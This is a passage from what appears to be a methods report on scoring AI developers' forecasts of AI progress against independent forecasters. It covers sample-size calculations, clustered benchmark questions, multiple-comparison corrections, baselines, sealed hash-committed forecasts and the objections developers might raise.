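No difficulty adjustment can correct for forecasters who choose questions on which they have private information. Suppose a developer has inside knowledge on 30 of 100 questions, and its Brier score is 0.10 better than the independent group's on those and 0.02 worse on the other 70. It would lead by 0.016 if it answered all 100 questions, but by 0.10 if it answered only the 30, even if those were no easier for anyone else. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) multiplies each forecaster's average by the share of questions they answered, which treats skipped questions as average performances. That would reduce the developer's lead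 to 0.03, still almost double its lead on all 100 questions.

A stricter rule is to require everyone who signs up to answer nearly every question. ForecastBench requires AI systems to answer 95% of the questions and counts each missing answer as a forecast of 50%. But developers that expect to do badly can still stay out, so the result would apply only to those that took part. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) concedes that it is hard to justify one adjustment over another, so the organiser should choose the adjustment before seeing any scores.

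### How many questions the evaluation needs

To compare two forecasters, an evaluator subtracts one's Brier score from the other's on each question and averages the differences. If the questions are independent, the number needed is about:

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and d is the true average difference the evaluator wants to detect. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size).

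A standard deviation of 0.2 is a reasonable assumption for forecasters who often disagree. If one says 60% and the other 40%, their Brier scores differ by 0.20 whatever happens. On ForecastBench in October 2025, for example, superforecasters were on average 0.05 better than GPT-4 and 0.02 better than GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. With s at 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 125 independent questions, and detecting one of 0.02 takes about 784.

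Questions about AI are rarely independent. If they come in clusters of m related questions, and the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.2, this factor is also 2.8:

| True difference in Brier score | Independent questions | Clusters of ten, correlation 0.2 | Clusters of ten, correlation 0.5 |
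|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 31 | 88 | 172 |
| 0.05 | 125 | 350 | 690 |
| 0.02 | 784 | 2,200 | 4,300 |

By comparison, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 38 resolved questions by mid-2025, and most of those weren't about AI.

### Why AI benchmarks form clusters

A better training method or more computing power usually improves a model's coding, mathematics and computer use together, so benchmark scores tend to rise together. If a developer's forecasts are all higher than an independent group's, the developer will be more accurate on most benchmarks when progress is fast and less accurate on most when it is slow. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts regard the underestimates of AI progress between 2022 and 2026 as "one big correlated failure". Outcomes taken from one set of measurements, such as METR's time horizons, can also share errors.

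Adding questions to a cluster soon adds little information. With a correlation of 0.2, ten questions are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are still worth fewer than five. If every benchmark question in a year belonged to one such cluster, it would take at least 25 years to collect the equivalent of 125 independent questions. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because different skills don't all improve together, but it shows why one unusually fast or slow year isn't enough to establish the ranking.

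An organiser can reduce the problem by asking about relative progress, such as which of two benchmark scores will rise more or which developer will lead at the end of the year. A forecaster can't do well on these questions just by expecting fast progress everywhere.

Metaculus handles clusters by giving related questions less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, each gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three questions therefore get 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5. Ten get a total of about 3.1, close to the 3.6 in the calculation above. In the 2024 tournament, weighting moved one bot from 13th place to sixth, because three of its worst forecasts were about geomagnetic storms and so counted for less. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about the weights, so an organiser should set them before forecasting begins.

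### Close results and lucky winners

In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, the professionals beat the bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' probabilities, so on average the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability only about 0.3% higher than the bots did. The high p-value means the contest found no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that the two sides are equal.

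The organiser should decide in advance how large a gap still counts as a tie, and declare one only if the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. In spring, the bots' score relative to the professionals was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That result would be a tie with a margin of five points but undecided with a margin of three.

ForecastBench's July results need similar care. The Forecasting Research Institute says that the 95% intervals of many leading AI entries overlap substantially, and that the results fit AI matching superforecasters better than AI beating them. Its p-values for the difference from superforecasters were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Two forecasters can still be distinguishable when their intervals overlap. If both answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract their scores question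 by question, which removes much of the effect of question difficulty and may reveal a clear difference. ForecastBench can't compare its newer entries with superforecasters this way, because the superforecasters answered in 2024.

The composition of each side also affects the result. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points in summer, while a team of the ten best bots was almost level. Metaculus had picked those ten by their scores on other questions, so they weren't chosen for lucky answers in the contest itself. A comparison of developers and independent groups should match a company's official forecast with one institute's, and a staff panel with an outside panel of the same size. Otherwise, the median of 300 experts could beat a chief executive mainly because averaging removes individual errors.

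A contest with hundreds of entries will also produce winners by luck. By August 2026, Dominus could test 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and only two, Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median, looked significantly better. About 90 entries could plausibly have been exactly as accurate as the price, and each of those had a 2.5% chance of looking better by luck, which would produce about two false winners. After Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, no entry demonstrably beat the market. To pass on its own, an entry would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001, and Cassi's was 0.004.

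Dominus thinks it is fair to judge the superforecasters and Cassi without the correction, because other people had already singled them out. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human reference group before the outcomes were known, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because Cassi's system had already ranked first on market questions.

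Even a small contest of nine forecasters has 36 pairs to compare. If all nine were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still find about two false differences. Dividing the 5% by 36 is a simple correction, but it raises the number of independent questions needed to detect a difference of 0.05 from 125 to about 260. Naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploratory requires fewer questions.

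### Baseline forecasts

Every evaluation should include at least three baselines: no change, a continued trend and an AI forecasting system. The "no change" forecast should start from a score that the judge measured with the same set-up it will use for the outcome. The trend forecast needs a fixed formula and starting year, because METR's data support doubling times from 89 to 197 days.

If forecasters receive a market price or crowd forecast along with the question, copying it is another baseline. Dominus calculates that copying the price ForecastBench supplied would earn about 71 points on the Brier Index. The institute's own basic models scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it, so even with the price they would have done better by submitting it unchanged.

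An AI forecasting system can answer every question on the chosen day, so the evaluator can also use its answers to compare people who answered different questions. The organiser has to run it on live questions, because it may have seen the answers to questions about past events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes questions about future events as the ideal test. A system that does well on general questions may still forecast AI progress poorly. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and counts this among their underestimates.

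AI forecasters also create a conflict of interest, because most of them run on models from the companies under evaluation. In a survey of bot makers after Metaculus's spring tournament, the ten best performers outside Metaculus's own entries all reported using OpenAI models. If such a system served as the baseline for OpenAI's forecasts, OpenAI could influence the baseline through training, or test it privately before submitting its own answers. Even without manipulation, the model may have absorbed the company's expectations from its training data.

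The organiser can limit this by running the same instructions on models from several developers and leaving out a developer's own model when judging that developer. At least one system should use an open-weight model, which the organiser can run on its own computers. Using one may reduce accuracy only slightly. In Metaculus's spring comparison of bots with identical instructions, the best bot used GPT-5.1 and averaged 11.3 points (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5), while one using an open-weight DeepSeek model averaged 7.2 (3.8 to 10.6).

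### How developers could take part

xAI and Google DeepMind have already entered AI systems in ForecastBench, so some developers are willing to have forecasts scored in public. But a bad forecast of share prices reveals nothing about a company's plans. Sarma and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to share measurements of how far AI automates their research, because of competition and worries about regulators and reputation. They suggest industry-wide commitments or agreements arranged by governments, so that no company has to go first. The same approach could work for forecasts.

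Sealed forecasts would let a company commit to a forecast without revealing it immediately. The company writes down its forecast, adds a long random string and runs both through a public hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. It publishes the code on the closing date. When it later reveals the forecast and the string, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company changed neither. Without the random string, an outsider could try all 101 whole-number percentages and see which one produced the code.

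A company could still open only the forecasts that came true. To prevent this, an escrow agent could hold copies and open all of them on a fixed date. Alternatively, the organiser could give every unopened forecast the worst possible Brier score, which is 1.

Anonymous staff panels would require less from the company. A panel with more than the 20 company employees in LEAP could answer the same questions as an equally large group of outsiders, but the company could still disown the answers.

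An outside evaluator with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic could also collect and hold a company's official forecasts, check them against unreleased results and publish the scores without the results. The contract should guarantee that the evaluator can publish the scores, the number of forecasts and any cancelled questions, to avoid redactions like those in METR's report.

### Objections from developers

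A company might object that even a sealed forecast could leak. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that its next model will reach some score by March. Anyone who saw this forecast could tell roughly when the company plans to finish training. The organiser could leave out questions about unreleased models, but inside knowledge should help most on those questions. If an evaluator who already has access to the company's data held the forecasts, the organiser could keep these questions with little added risk.

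The legal objection is harder to answer. Suppose a company selling shares privately forecasts a 70% chance that a dangerous capability will appear within a year, while its prospectus mentions the capability only as a possibility. If the forecast becomes public, investors could use it to argue that the prospectus misled them, and sealing it wouldn't necessarily keep it out of court. The company could reduce this risk by waiting until its share offering is over or by forecasting only industry-wide outcomes. Some lawyers would probably still advise against taking part, and an organiser can't promise that there is no risk.

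Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. A company that predicts a score of 90% may move staff to that benchmark to avoid embarrassment, and competitors may hurry if it predicts rapid progress. Sealing the forecast prevents competitors from reacting to it, but the company's own managers still know the prediction. The organiser can therefore ask each developer mainly about its competitors and the industry, and report separately on questions whose outcomes the developer can influence.

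### Reporting the result

The organiser should give each forecaster a range of ranks, because a single league table would hide most of the uncertainty. It can estimate the range by bootstrapping, which means drawing whole clusters of questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the ranking thousands of times. If a developer's panel comes first in 60% of these samples, second in 30% and third in 10%, its 95% range runs from first to third. Bootstrapping can make results look too certain when there are few questions. For one bot in 2024, Metaculus got an interval from −8.2 to 20.6 by bootstrapping and from −14 to 28 with a standard t-test. The organiser should publish the wider interval.

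The report should also give the share of the declared measures on which each side wins, and name those measures so that readers can find the one that suits their decision. Winning on six of eight measures doesn't mean a 75% chance of being the better forecaster, because the measures all use the same forecasts and outcomes. If one forecaster dominates the other, every proper score will give the same order.

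If the interval for the main difference includes zero, the organiser should report "no ranking" and the interval. If the interval for the difference in Brier scores runs from −0.01 to 0.01, an official can rely on either side without losing much accuracy. If it runs from −0.10 to 0.10, one side may be far better, and the organiser needs more questions to find out which.
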